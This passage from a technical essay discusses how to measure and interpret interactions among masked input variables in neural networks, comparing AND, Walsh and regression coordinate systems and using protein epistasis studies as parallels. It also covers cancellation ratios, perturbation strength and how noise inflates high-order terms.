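A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, too many to mask every subset, so researchers have to group pixels into larger variables, leave some of the image unmasked, or do both. Zhang and colleagues divided each image into 25 blocks and selected the ten with the largest average activation, leaving the other 15 visible. For another test, which had to cover the whole image, they merged neighboring blocks to get 13 variables, because 25 would have required over 33 million runs per image.

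Merging variables can hide cancellation. When variables are merged into blocks, the coefficient of a set of blocks is the sum of the original coefficients of all the sets of variables that contain at least one variable from each of those blocks and none from any other block. Positive and negative coefficients in the same sum cancel, so the gross strength falls or stays the same. The signed sum does not change, so the cancellation ratio rises or stays the same. Merging the ten variables of the saturation example into five pairs raises the ratio from 0.018 to 0.065. A ratio from ten patches therefore cannot be compared directly with one from 13 patches or from individual words.

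Leaving part of the input visible changes what the order of an interaction means. If 15 blocks always stay in place, the coefficient of a pair includes that pair's interactions with every combination of the 15, so a term that looks pairwise may depend on a dozen blocks. Even with all ten selected blocks masked, the input still contains most of the image, so the signed sum measures only what those ten blocks add.

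It is best to choose the groups before looking at the terms, and to base them on parts that can change separately when the network is in use, such as the breast and the leaves in the bird photographs. Two halves of the same leaf could well be one variable.

### How strongly to perturb

Completely removing part of a network or its input can push the network into a state it never enters in normal use. In *Structure is not mechanism*, Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) measured this effect by disabling parts of the network rather than parts of the input. They studied DNABERT-2, a model trained to fill in hidden pieces of DNA sequences, and tested two rows of a weight matrix in one feed-forward layer. Each row computes one number of the layer's output. They ran the test on 256 stretches of the human genome and used the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, as the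 output.

Setting one row to zero raised the loss by 0.0218, and setting the other to zero raised it by 0.0064. Setting both to zero raised it by 2.0400, which gives an interaction of +2.0118. Halving both rows instead gave an interaction of +0.0528, about 38 times smaller. If the interaction were proportional to the product of the two reductions, halving both rows would have left a quarter of it, or about 0.50. The much smaller value suggests that most of the +2.01 arises only under severe damage. Tzanakakis and colleagues warn that full ablation can enter nonlinear failure regimes.

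The rows show some dependence on each other both when halved and when set to zero. The researchers also fitted models to many combinations of ten rows and tested them on 20 held-out combinations. Adding pairwise terms to an additive model raised the held-out R² from 0.52 to 0.89 with halved rows, and from 0.58 to 0.79 with rows at zero. The same pair had the largest pairwise coefficient in both cases. But none of the fitted models included a curved scale. A loss that stays low until the damage passes some threshold and then rises steeply could produce the interaction between these two rows, and the pair's top ranking does not rule this out.

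In SmolLM2-1.7B, a text model, removing one row raised the loss by 287.2% and removing another raised it by 2.2%, but removing both raised it by only 2.1%. Removing the second row therefore does slight harm on its own but repairs almost all the damage from removing the first, and no increasing change of scale can explain that reversal. A mistake in restoring the weights between tests could also produce such a cancellation, so the researchers repeated the measurements with separate code and got the same values.

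One can also mask inputs partially, by replacing two image patches with an equal blend of the original and the baseline and leaving the rest of the image visible. The patches' interaction is then measured again. If it falls to about a quarter of its value under full masking, it behaves like a product of the two changes. If it almost disappears, the full-masking value depends on severe masking and is a poor guide to the effect of milder changes in the data.

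## Choosing a coordinate system and measuring cancellation

Masking ten variables in every combination produces 1,024 outputs, and AND coefficients are only one way to write those outputs as a sum. Geneticists have the same freedom when they model how a sequence determines a trait. Posfai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships* that one can often change such a model's parameters without changing its predictions. Researchers can interpret the parameter values only after adding rules that fix them.

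A set of such rules works like a coordinate system. Choosing a different set can change the terms, and therefore the gross strength and the cancellation ratio, without changing the network or any of its outputs.

### Walsh coefficients

An AND coefficient measures changes from one starting point, the fully masked input. A Walsh coefficient averages over all combinations of the other variables. For a set S of variables it is

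w(S) = 2^(−n) · Σ (−1)^m · v(T), summed over all 2^n sets T of present variables,

where m is the number of variables in S that T leaves masked. For a single variable, this is half the difference between the average output with the variable present and the average output with it masked. For a pair, it is half the difference between the average output when the two variables are in the same state (both present or both masked) and the average when they are in different states. The coefficient of the empty set is the average of all the outputs.

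In the "not good" example, the four outputs were 0.2 for the blank input, −0.5 for "not", 2.0 for "good" and −1.4 for both words.

| Set | AND coefficient | Walsh coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| empty set | 0.2 | 0.075 |
| "not" | −0.7 | −1.025 |
| "good" | +1.8 | +0.225 |
| "not" and "good" | −2.7 | −0.675 |
| Cancellation ratio | 0.31 | 0.77 |

Both columns of coefficients add up to −1.4, the output for the intact phrase. We get the output for a masked version from the Walsh coefficients by flipping the sign of each coefficient once for every masked variable in its set, then adding the results. The cancellation ratio again leaves out the empty-set term, so in Walsh coordinates the signed sum is the output minus the average output, rather than the output minus the blank score.

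The squares of the nonconstant Walsh coefficients add up to the variance of the outputs over all masked versions of the input, so each order has a definite share of the variance. AND coefficients don't divide the variance this way because their terms overlap too much. For example, three variables can be present together only if each pair of them is.

A Walsh coefficient also cannot exceed half the range of the outputs, because it is half the difference between two averages of them. An AND coefficient of order k is the sum of 2^(k−1) outputs minus the sum of 2^(k−1) others, so it can be as large as 2^(k−1) times the range, which is 512 times at order 10.

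### How AND, Walsh and regression terms are related

Poelwijk and colleagues compare three definitions of epistasis. Biochemists usually measure a mutation's effects from a single wild-type sequence, which gives AND coefficients. A second definition averages the same difference over every genetic background to give ε(S). For a set of k mutations, ε(S) = 2^k · w(S), so these averages are Walsh coefficients on a different scale. The third definition, which evolutionary biologists often use, is regression, which fits terms up to some order r to all the data by least squares.

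All three definitions turn out to be weighted versions of one calculation, the Walsh–Hadamard transform. We can convert between the first two with

ε(S) = Σ (1/2)^d · I(R) and I(S) = Σ (−1/2)^d · ε(R),

where each sum covers every set R that contains S, and d is the number of extra variables in R. A background average is therefore the AND coefficient plus half of each term one order higher, a quarter of each term two orders higher, and so on. A regression that stops at order r gives the second formula with all sets larger than r left out. Its highest-order terms equal the background averages. If it includes all orders, it reproduces the AND coefficients exactly.

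The three-mutation protein from the first section had a cancellation ratio of 0.02. The table gives its terms in each coordinate system, in kilocalories per mole.

| Mutations | AND coefficient | Regression to order 2 | Background average | Walsh coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G330T | +0.59 | +0.17 | −0.51 | −0.26 |
| H372A | +2.05 | +1.63 | +0.23 | +0.12 |
| T-2F | +2.22 | +1.80 | −0.41 | −0.21 |
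| G330T and H372A | −0.70 | +0.13 | +0.13 | +0.03 |
| G330T and T-2F | −2.33 | −1.50 | −1.50 | −0.38 |
| H372A and T-2F | −3.76 | −2.92 | −2.92 | −0.73 |
| all three | +1.67 | – | +1.67 | +0.21 |
| Gross strength | 13.3 | 8.2 | – | 1.9 |
| Cancellation ratio | 0.02 | 0.08 | – | 0.63 |

The background averages have no ratio because they do not add up to an output.

T-2F shows why the numbers differ so much. It raises the binding energy by 2.22 in the wild type but lowers it by 1.54 when H372A is present, so its average effect is small. In AND coordinates, the 2.22 increase stays in the sum and the pairwise terms must cancel it. The ratio also rises because it now measures the distance from the average energy (−1.21) rather than from the wild-type energy (−0.28).

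Walsh coordinates do not always remove the cancellation. Poelwijk and colleagues also analyze four mutations in the Shaker potassium channel, a pore that lets potassium ions through cell membranes. The trait is the free energy of opening the pore. The AND coefficients have a gross strength of 138.6 and a signed sum of −5.55, for a ratio of 0.04. Walsh coordinates reduce the gross strength to 8.3, but the ratio for the channel with all four mutations is still only 0.10, because its energy of −7.52 is close to the average of −8.33 over all 16 channels. The wild type, at −1.97, is further from the average and has a ratio of 0.77, although its Walsh coefficients differ only in sign.

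The channel also shows that the apparent size of an interaction depends heavily on scaling. The four-way background average is 19.07, while the lower-order background averages have a mean size below 2, and Poelwijk and colleagues conclude that the four sites work as one cooperative unit. As a Walsh coefficient, the same four-way term is 19.07/16 = 1.19. It accounts for 19% of the variance among the 16 channels, compared with 52% for the four single-mutation terms.

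### Parity and the ten-way AND

Suppose a network computes parity, so it outputs 1 when an odd number of its ten variables are present and 0 otherwise. Its AND coefficients are (−2)^(k−1) at order k, or +1 for single variables, −2 for pairs, +4 for triples and −512 for the full set. The gross strength is (3^10 − 1)/2 = 29,524. With all ten variables present the output is 0, the same as for the blank input, so the cancellation ratio is 0.

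If parity is the rule this network was supposed to learn, the network is right on all 1,024 inputs, and it would be a mistake to treat its canceling terms as a sign of overfitting. In Walsh coordinates, the network has only two terms, a constant of ½ and a coefficient of −½ for the set of all ten variables. The large canceling terms are gone, and the ratio is 1.

A network that outputs 1 only when all ten variables are present is the reverse case. It has a single AND coefficient of 1. If s is +1 for a present variable and −1 for a masked one, the output is the product of ten factors of (1 + s)/2, one per variable. Multiplying them out gives 1,024 Walsh terms, each with a coefficient of 1/1,024. On the intact input, the terms all have the same sign. On each of the other 1,023 inputs, they cancel almost completely, with a ratio of about 0.001. *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning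 Polynomials* (2026) gives this growth in the number of terms as a reason to prefer AND coordinates for functions made of local conjunctions, and develops its method in those coordinates.

No one coordinate system is clearly the best fit for real networks. *SPEX* (2025) masks parts of a language model's input and computes Walsh coefficients from its outputs. It reports that few coefficients are large and that these involve few variables. The Shanghai group also finds few large terms when it uses AND and OR coordinates.

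These findings can both be true, even where the Shanghai group sees high-order terms. The highest order with a nonzero term is the same in Walsh and AND coordinates, but the sizes of the coefficients differ greatly. If a ten-variable network has an easily overlooked order-10 Walsh coefficient of 0.001, its order-10 AND coefficient is about 1. The conversion multiplies any output noise in that Walsh coefficient by the same factor. *ProxySPEX* (2025) uses this conversion to turn each Walsh term into AND terms for its set of variables and all subsets of that set.

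### What the coefficient η measures

In symbols, the cancellation coefficient of Zhang and colleagues from the first section is

η = Σ |A_k| / gross strength,

where A_k is the sum of all terms of order k, with separate sums for AND terms and OR terms. It ranges from 0, when the terms within every order cancel completely, to 1.

They introduced η to bound the number of noticeable terms a network can have. Their upper bound is M/(ητ), where τ is the size at which a term counts as noticeable and M is the smallest total of |A_k| that fits the network's average outputs at each number of unmasked variables. If η were close to 0, the bound would be too high to be useful. They report that η averaged 0.376 for language models and 0.247 for image networks, and that it was above 0.1 for over 96.6% of the language inputs and over 86.9% of the images. They describe this as limited cancellation, which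 is reasonable for their purpose, since a bound ten times larger than at η = 1 can still be informative.

"Limited" is misleading as a description of the terms themselves. A mean of 0.247 implies that about three quarters of the gross strength cancels within orders. Within an order, the terms of the weaker sign are about three fifths as strong as those of the stronger sign. For up to 13% of the images, at least 90% of the strength cancels.

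However, values this low can arise by chance. If each order had ten terms of equal size and coin flips decided their signs, η would average 0.246. With four such terms, it would average 0.375. This is only a benchmark, since real terms differ in size and number. Still, the published means do not show that training has balanced the terms against one another.

As the three-mutation protein showed, η doesn't measure cancellation between orders. Parity's AND coefficients are equal within each order, so its η is 1, meaning no cancellation, even though the coefficients have a gross strength of 29,524 and add up to 0. The Shaker channel's η is also 1, because its AND coefficients change sign only from one order to the next.

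Adding OR terms does not fix this for parity. The fitting procedure minimizes gross strength. Since parity depends only on how many variables are present, we can replace the terms of each order with their average and still fit the outputs. If an order contained terms of opposite sign, averaging them would lower the gross strength, so the best fit has no such order. The same argument applies to the saturation curve from the previous section. The cancellation ratio will therefore show cancellation that comes from a curved output scale acting on identical variables, but η will not.

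### Purifying main effects and interactions

*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) studies models that add up effects of single variables, called main effects, and pairwise interactions. In such a model, one can move part of an interaction into the main effects without changing any prediction, so the same model can have contradictory descriptions. The paper calls an interaction pure if it contains only variation that no smaller set of variables can explain. The functional ANOVA, a decomposition related to analysis of variance, uses this rule.

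Their algorithm starts from a table of the interaction's values for every combination of two variables:

1. Subtract the average of each row from that row and add it to the first variable's main effect.
2. Do the same with the columns and the second variable.
3. Repeat until every row and column averages zero.
4. Move the average of each main effect into the constant.

For an AND of two variables, the interaction table starts with 1 where both are present and 0 elsewhere. The row averages are 0 and ½, and subtracting them leaves a row of zeros and a row with −½ and +½. The column averages are now −¼ and +¼, and subtracting them leaves +¼ where the variables are in the same state and −¼ where they differ. The subtracted averages give a constant of ¼ and a main effect for each variable of +¼ when it is present and −¼ when it is masked. With equal weights, purification gives the Walsh coefficients.

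The AND and OR of two variables have pure interactions of the same size and opposite sign. Their only other difference is the constant, which is ¼ for AND and ¾ for OR.

This can change conclusions about real models. In a model of California house prices, the unpurified interaction between latitude and longitude implied that the most expensive real estate was in the Pacific Ocean, and purification removed this. Lengerich and colleagues re-examine an earlier simulation study that seemed to show that random forests, which combine many decision trees, are bad at learning genetic interactions. Four of the study's five simulated rules contained an interaction. After purification, all four interactions had the same strength, but the main effects differed by up to threefold. The forests recovered the interactions better when the main effects were strong.

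The averages can also give more weight to some combinations than to others. In a model trained to imitate COMPAS, a system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, changing the weights altered the size of the main effects and occasionally their sign. Lengerich and colleagues think the weights should come from the true distribution of the data, but that distribution is seldom known. Posfai and colleagues show that the familiar coordinate systems belong to one family, in which equal weights give the averaged system and putting all the weight on one sequence gives the wild-type system.

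Weighting input combinations by their frequency in the training data can hide cancellation that matters after a distribution shift. In the training data for the bird classifier f = 50·x1x2x3 − 49·x1x2x4, yellow breasts (x3) and green leaves (x4) always appear together. On every combination with nonzero weight, f therefore equals x1x2x3, so a decomposition can match the training data without any large opposing terms. The functional ANOVA is also not unique here, because x3 and x4 determine each other. With equal weights on all combinations, the Walsh coefficients have a gross strength of 49.9 and a ratio of 0.02, so the cancellation remains visible. The weights need to cover the combinations that might occur after the shift.

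*ORACLE* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to neural networks. It fits main effects and pairwise interactions to a network's outputs on a grid of input values, then adjusts the resulting tables so that their rows and columns sum to zero. Kim and colleagues recommend the method mainly for tabular and scientific data, where each input has a clear meaning. The method leaves interactions among three or more inputs in a remainder, so it cannot detect the high-order cancellation that the Shanghai group associates with overfitting.

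### Reference-free or reference-based?

The geneticists who disagree about the output scale also disagree about which coordinates best describe a protein, and the choice affects how much high-order interaction they report. Park and colleagues define each effect relative to the average of all sequences and call this reference-free analysis. When each site has two states, like a variable that is either present or masked, these effects equal Walsh coefficients up to sign.

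Their main argument for this system is that the reference-free model explains the most variance of all models that stop at a given order. With the S-shaped output scale, single effects explained a median of 91% of the variance in their 20 datasets. Adding pairwise terms gave the 96% mentioned in the previous section, and third-order terms added a median of only 2 percentage points. They also computed AND-type terms directly from each wild type, up to order 3, and used them to predict sequences with more mutations. The median R² was below 0.2, which would mean that higher-order epistasis accounts for most of the variation.

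Dupic and colleagues reply that this comparison is unfair because most of the original studies fitted their wild-type terms by regression, which uses all the data, rather than by subtracting individual measurements. A regression that stops at a given order makes the same predictions in both coordinate systems, and a linear formula converts one set of terms into the other. They conclude that the two sides describe the same landscape and disagree only about how to interpret its coefficients.

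They also object to the name "reference-free". The averages depend on which mutations the experiment includes, so adding one site changes all of them. AND coefficients do not change if the added site was in its wild-type state before. In a neural network, they stay the same only if the added variable was previously masked. The Shanghai group leaves unselected image blocks visible, so adding one of those blocks to the analysis changes the AND coefficients too.

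In *On the Analysis of Protein Genetic Architecture* (Park, Metzger and Thornton, 2024), the original researchers accept that a linear formula connects the two sets of terms but think their critics overstate its importance, because calculating even the average output from wild-type terms requires every term of every order. They also argue that regression does not estimate the wild-type terms as defined, because it adjusts the low-order terms to absorb variation due to the omitted high-order terms.

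Both sides use the same example, a protein with two sites that outputs 1 if both are in state B and 0 otherwise (a two-way AND). Measured from the sequence AA, it has no single effects and one interaction of 1. In the averaged system, the constant, both single effects and the interaction are all ¼, and the single effects explain 67% of the variance. Single effects computed directly from a reference sequence explain 0%, 33% or 67%, depending on the reference, but fitting them by regression gives 67% for every reference. Park and colleagues think the regression distorts the wild-type model, while their critics take its result as evidence that the models are equivalent.

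The sharpest disagreement is over whether high-order terms can be widespread and large but explain little variance. Dupic and colleagues say they can, and report that some fifth-order terms in their data on the antibody CR9114 reach 0.5, with an estimated error of about 0.005. Park and colleagues call the idea self-contradictory and attribute the finding to biased fitting and inflated noise.

Arithmetic supports Dupic and colleagues' claim that this is possible. The ten-way AND has a coefficient of 1 and no noise, but its output is 1 so rarely that its variance over all inputs is only 0.001. Likewise, a fifth-order term of 0.5, if it is the highest order in the regression, corresponds to a Walsh coefficient of 0.5/32 = 0.016 and contributes about 0.0002 to the variance. Such a term can still matter a great deal for the few sequences that have all five mutations. The warning about noise is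 important when judging whether a particular high-order term is real.

The two sides disagree less about when to use each system. Park and colleagues accept wild-type terms for studying mutations near one particular sequence. Dupic and colleagues accept averaged terms for traits such as fitness in populations that mix their genes, where average effects determine selection. There is also some physical evidence for averaging. When Faure and colleagues fitted sparse models to genetic data, those built from background averages more often included interactions between sites that touch each other.

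Neither choice is natural for a masked network. The AND coefficient of a single variable depends only on inputs with at most one of the ten variables present. Walsh coefficients weight all the masked versions equally, and 89% of these have between three and seven variables present. Poelwijk and colleagues similarly object to averaging over all possible proteins, because most of them would not work. AND coefficients are better for studying how the network's output for one input builds up as variables are added to a blank. Walsh coefficients are better for studying how much the output varies across partly masked inputs, and which groups of variables account for that variation.

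### Reporting cancellation in two systems

The table compares the measures on examples from this and earlier sections. The ten-way OR is the earlier rule with ten redundant words. All ratios are computed on the input with every variable or mutation present.

| Example | Gross strength, AND | Gross strength, Walsh | Ratio, AND | Ratio, Walsh | η, AND terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of ten variables | 29,524 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
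| Ten-way AND | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten-way OR | 1,023 | 1.0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Bird classifier f | 99 | 49.9 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Three-mutation protein | 13.3 | 1.9 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Shaker channel | 138.6 | 8.3 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 1 |

Parity's terms cancel in AND coordinates but not in Walsh coordinates, while the fragile bird classifier's terms cancel in both. The harmless ten-way OR's terms also cancel in both, so checking both systems does not distinguish it from the bird classifier. A third system, which starts from the intact input and counts masked variables instead of present ones, removes the OR's cancellation. The OR then has a single term of −1, because its score falls only when all ten words are masked. But in this system the ten-way AND has 1,023 terms that nearly cancel.

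The OR and the bird classifier f also differ in the range of their outputs, which does not depend on the choice of coordinates. The OR's outputs stay between 0 and 1 on every masked input, while f's range from −49 to 50. Walsh coefficients can be large only if the outputs vary widely, so a high Walsh gross strength is more worrying than a high AND gross strength.

Researchers who report cancellation should therefore measure it in at least two coordinate systems, normally AND and Walsh, and give the gross strength and the range of the outputs alongside each ratio. This needs no further runs of the network, because both sets of terms can be computed from the same 2^n outputs. If the terms cancel in only one system, the cancellation depends on the choice of coordinates and should not count as a warning about the network. If they cancel in both, the researcher still has to check that a simple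 rule such as OR does not explain the cancellation and that the terms are larger than the noise.

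## Separating real high-order terms from noise

An AND coefficient of order ten adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs. Small errors in those outputs can add up to a large coefficient, even if the network has no ten-way interaction.

### How errors grow with order

Suppose each masked output contains an independent random error with standard deviation σ. The AND coefficient of k variables is a sum of 2^k outputs, each added or subtracted. The variances of independent errors add up in either case, so the coefficient's variance is 2^k·σ² and its standard deviation is σ·2^(k/2), which is 2σ for two variables and 32σ for ten. OR terms are alternating sums of the same length, so their errors grow equally fast. A Walsh coefficient over ten variables also combines 1,024 outputs but divides the result by 1,024, so its standard deviation is σ/32 at every order.

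If a network's true output is the same for every mask, all of its terms come from error. If the errors are normally distributed, the average absolute value of a term is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. Multiplying this average by the number of terms at each order gives the expected gross strength at that order.

| Order | Number of terms | Standard deviation of one AND coefficient | Gross strength, AND | Gross strength, Walsh |
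|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.4σ | 11σ | 0.2σ |
| 2 | 45 | 2σ | 72σ | 1.1σ |
| 3 | 120 | 2.8σ | 271σ | 3.0σ |
| 4 | 210 | 4σ | 670σ | 5.2σ |
| 5 | 252 | 5.7σ | 1,137σ | 6.3σ |
| 6 | 210 | 8σ | 1,340σ | 5.2σ |
| 7 | 120 | 11.3σ | 1,083σ | 3.0σ |
| 8 | 45 | 16σ | 574σ | 1.1σ |
| 9 | 10 | 22.6σ | 181σ | 0.2σ |
| 10 | 1 | 32σ | 26σ | 0.02σ |
| All | 1,023 | | about 5,400σ | about 26σ |

The AND terms have a gross strength of about 5,400σ, with a peak at order six. Their signed sum is v(N) − v(∅), which depends on only two outputs and has a standard deviation of 1.4σ, so the cancellation ratio is about 0.0002. Noise therefore produces large AND terms of middle and high order that nearly cancel.

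The terms cancel because they share outputs. For example, the order-ten term and any order-nine term share 512 outputs, which always enter them with opposite signs, so their errors have a correlation of −0.71.

Noise also cancels in Walsh coordinates, where its ratio is about 0.03, so a low ratio in both AND and Walsh coordinates does not rule out noise. The gross strengths are more informative. If σ is 1% of the difference between the intact and blank scores, noise adds about 54 times that difference to the AND gross strength but about 0.25 times that difference to the Walsh gross strength.

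Discarding small terms does not reliably remove noise. Cheng and colleagues keep terms larger than 2% of the average difference between the intact and blank scores. If σ were 0.5% of that difference, noise alone would push about a third of the order-4 AND terms and three fifths of the order-6 terms over the threshold. Their fitting procedure therefore allows for noise by shifting each output by up to 2% of the average difference, choosing the shifts that minimize the gross strength. This should remove much of the noise, but it can also remove real interactions. In plain AND coordinates, shifts of that size can change an order-ten term by up to 20 times the average difference.

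### Where the noise in a network comes from

A trained network normally gives the same output every time it runs on the same masked input, so there is little measurement error apart from rounding. Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can only represent multiples of 0.0625 between 8 and 16. If all the outputs lie in that range, rounding them gives a σ of about 0.018, and this alone gives the AND terms a gross strength of about 97. Running the network in 32-bit precision makes this error very small.

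The training seed is another source of variation. It determines the random starting parameters and usually the order of the training examples. Networks trained on the same data with different seeds can give different outputs, especially on masked inputs unlike anything in the training data. The choice of baseline also changes the outputs, as an earlier section showed. When there are too many masks to run them all, the terms also depend on which masks the researcher samples.

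Whether such variation counts as noise depends on the question. Suppose ten bird classifiers trained with different seeds have similar order-1 and order-2 terms but different order-6 terms. The order-6 terms are then poor evidence about birds or the training data in general. They still describe how each network responds to masking, and may matter to someone using one of these networks.

These variations may also be correlated across masks. If a new seed adds the same amount to every output, only the empty-set term changes. If it also changes the variables' separate effects, the order-1 terms change too, but higher-order terms do not. In the worst case, errors of at most ε could all match the signs in the formula and change an order-ten AND coefficient by 1,024ε. So 32σ is a benchmark, and finding the actual error requires repeated measurements.

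### The spindle-shaped model

Cheng and colleagues propose that interactions that fail to generalize have a spindle-shaped distribution, with the largest gross strength at middle orders and little at either end. For n input variables, they model the strength of the positive terms of order m as

A(m) = β · Γ(αn + 1) / (Γ(m + 1) · Γ(αn − m + 1)),

and they use the same formula for the negative terms. Here β sets the overall size, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractional numbers. When α is 1, the formula is β times the number of sets of m variables. With ten variables, this peaks at order five, where there are 252 sets.

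The noise calculation above peaks at a higher order than the formula from Cheng and colleagues because it makes a different assumption about what is random. Cheng and colleagues start from a network with random parameters and treat each interaction term as a draw from a normal distribution. If the spread of that distribution is the same at every order, the strength of an order depends only on how many terms it has, which gives their formula. The calculation above instead assumes independent errors in the network's outputs. The spread then grows by a factor of √2 with each order, which moves the peak up to order six.

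These models would be hard to tell apart by fitting the formula to data, because α moves the peak to about αn/2. The formula includes α because not all the variables in a trained network interact, which suggests a value below 1. But with α = 1.2, the peak is at order six, and the curve stays within 8% of the noise calculation between orders four and seven when both have the same peak height.

A spindle shape can also come from a simple rule. The AND coefficients of the ten-way OR are all +1 or −1, so their strength at each order equals the number of sets of that size. Parity gives a spindle that peaks at order seven. In both examples, all terms of the same order have the same sign, whereas the formula gives positive and negative terms equal strength. Plotting the two signs separately can therefore reveal such a rule. The plot should average over many inputs, because noise terms of the same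 order tend to share a sign within one input (their η is about 0.5).

Cheng and colleagues partly agree with the noise interpretation. They suggest that features learned to fit a few hard examples act like random noise on most other examples. But they caution that their model describes a general trend and cannot be used to predict whether a particular interaction will generalize.

### What geneticists do about noise

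Geneticists have to deal with the same growth of error, and their safeguards carry over to networks:

1. Repeat the measurement independently. In genetics this can mean growing, sorting and sequencing the cells again. For a network, it can mean training copies with other seeds, using other baselines or drawing another sample of masks, depending on the claim.
2. Work out the error of each term. If the errors in the outputs are independent, their variances can be added as above. If they are not, which is likely for training seeds, compute the terms separately in each replicate and measure how much they vary.
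3. Compare each term with its error, allowing for the number of tests. If none of 1,023 terms is real, about ten will still pass a test at P < 0.01. Requiring about four standard errors reduces the chance of even one false positive to roughly 5%.
4. Predict outputs that were not part of the fit. For example, set aside 200 of the 1,024 masked inputs, estimate the terms from the rest, and check whether including high-order terms improves the predictions for those 200. An exact decomposition into AND coefficients is no use here, because it fits pure noise equally well.

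Faure and colleagues give an example of the second step, using two positions in a transfer RNA, a molecule that cells use to build proteins. Changing both positions to the base A has an effect of −0.80 ± 0.15. Made separately, the changes have effects of −0.13 ± 0.02 and −0.14 ± 0.05. The wild type is set to 0, with an error of 0.01. The interaction is −0.80 + 0.13 + 0.14 = −0.53. Its error is the square root of 0.15² + 0.02² + 0.05² + 0.01², or 0.16, so the interaction is more than three times its error. Changing both positions to T instead gives an interaction of 0.08 ± 0.04, which is only twice its error and so is much less certain to differ from zero.

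### All 8,192 versions of a fluorescent protein

Poelwijk, Socolich and Ranganathan (2019), in *Learning the pattern of epistasis linking genotype and phenotype in a protein*, applied these safeguards to a blue and a red fluorescent protein that differ by 13 mutations. They built all 2^13 = 8,192 combinations, put them into bacteria, and collected the brightest 1% of cells in each color. They measured each variant's brightness by using sequencing to compare how common it was before and after sorting. They fitted the output scale before computing any interactions. They also repeated the sorting and sequencing on the same population of bacteria, which tests the measurement but not the construction of the variants.

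After propagating the errors, they found 260 background-averaged terms with P < 0.01, including some of order seven. They then used different groups of terms to reconstruct the brightness of all the variants.

| Terms used | Number of terms | R² |
|---|---|---|
| all significant background averages | 260 | 0.98 |
| most informative background averages | 81 | 0.96 |
| most informative background averages | 48 | 0.94 |
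| all background averages up to order 2 | 92 | 0.87 |
| significant terms relative to the blue protein | 31 | −0.04 |

The AND-type terms in the last row have a negative R², which means they predict worse than the average brightness would. Error propagation helps explain the difference. A pairwise term measured from one protein has an error of 2σ, but averaging it over 2,048 backgrounds reduces this to 0.04σ. At order seven, averaging over 64 backgrounds reduces the error from 11.3σ to 1.4σ.

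The poor result for AND terms also reflects the coordinate system. Even when Poelwijk and colleagues ignored significance, they needed all the AND terms up to order 11 for a reasonable fit. So the missing terms were not necessarily zero, but most were indistinguishable from noise in the experiment. A researcher can instead estimate the averaged terms first, drop the ones that look like noise, and convert the rest to AND coefficients. This works only if the dropped terms are negligible, because the conversion greatly magnifies the error from wrongly dropping a high-order term.

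Probably fewer than 80 of the 260 significant terms are false positives. If the threshold applied to each term separately, chance would produce about 80. But it would also produce about 24 among the 2,380 candidates above order seven, and the study found none there, so the test seems to have been stricter than its nominal level. False positives would also be most numerous at orders six and seven, which have the most candidates, but the significant terms are most numerous at orders three and four.

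The prediction test is more convincing than the R² of 0.98, which measures how well the 260 terms reconstruct the same measurements they came from. The researchers took random samples of 6% to 11% of the variants, or roughly 500 to 900 proteins, and looked for terms that reproduced each sample while keeping the sum of the terms' absolute values small. The resulting terms, many of them high-order, accurately predicted the brightness of all 8,192 variants. High-order interactions can therefore be real and measurable, at least when a few of them explain most of the data.

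### Two warnings from protein models

Machine-learning models of proteins let us compare a network's interactions with measured ones. In *Beyond Tokens*, Rahimimovassagh, Garibay and Yousefi (2026) used measurements of nearly all amino-acid combinations at four positions in the protein GB1. They trained small neural networks on 424 variants with at most two mutations, then compared the Walsh coefficients of the networks' predictions with the measured ones. The table gives the range of average R² for four network designs, each trained with 20 seeds.

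| Order | R² between predicted and measured coefficients |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 to 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.49 to 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.12 to 0.23 |
| 4 | −0.04 to 0.05 |

At order three, the standard deviation between seeds was about 0.1, which is large compared with the averages. Adding hidden layers to the simplest network raised its third-order R² by about 0.2 but did not significantly improve its fourth-order R². A network can therefore learn the low-order interactions reasonably well while its high-order terms bear little relation to the protein. This was a difficult test because the training set contained no triple or quadruple mutants. Measurement noise may also explain part of the decline, since Walsh coefficients have the same absolute error at every order, which makes the smaller ones less reliable.

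The other warning comes from a claim that failed to replicate. In *ORBIT-FMIB*, Rahimimovassagh, Garibay and colleagues (2026) tested whether the later layers of ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences, lose more information about high-order interactions than about low-order ones. For each layer and each set of positions, they trained auxiliary networks to estimate how closely the layer's values were related to the measured interactions. They then divided the last layer's estimate by the highest estimate for any layer.

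In the first run, this fraction was 0.107 lower for high-order interactions than for low-order ones. Removing every group of variants that contained one common amino acid increased the difference to 0.184. This seemed to confirm the result, but it was not an independent replicate. When the researchers retrained all 1,395 auxiliary networks with the same code, data and seeds, the difference shrank to 0.017. Two other reasonable ways of pairing examples during the evaluation gave differences of 0.011 in the same direction and 0.015 in the opposite direction. The researchers concluded that the question remains open.

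Some of the same researchers then audited the method in *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?* (Rahimimovassagh, Karwowski and Yousefi, 2026). They argue that choosing the highest of 31 noisy scores inflates the peak, and they found that a direct comparison of scores varied much less between seeds. Fixing the seed also does not guarantee the same result on different hardware. When they retrained one auxiliary network with the same seed on two machines with different graphics processors, the scores were −0.064 and +0.623, and each exactly matched one of the two original runs.

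The audit recommends at least three independent replications and two ways of pairing the examples before anyone reports a difference between orders. It also recommends a control with deliberately mismatched examples, to show what score the method gives when there is no real relationship. A simpler linear method recovered the measured coefficients from ESM-2 with an R² of 0.98 at order one and 0.82 at order four. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues warn that some of this decline may reflect noisier high-order measurements, and they had not yet calculated the highest R² that the noise at each order would allow.

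### Inputs too large to enumerate

Running every mask is impossible for a whole page of text. The method in *SPEX* can handle about 1,000 variables if only a few Walsh coefficients are large and each involves few variables. It works as follows:

1. Draw eight random mask patterns and run the network on all 256 ways of combining them. A Walsh transform of these outputs gives 256 sums. Each sum contains many Walsh coefficients, but if few coefficients are large, many of the sums will contain only one large coefficient.
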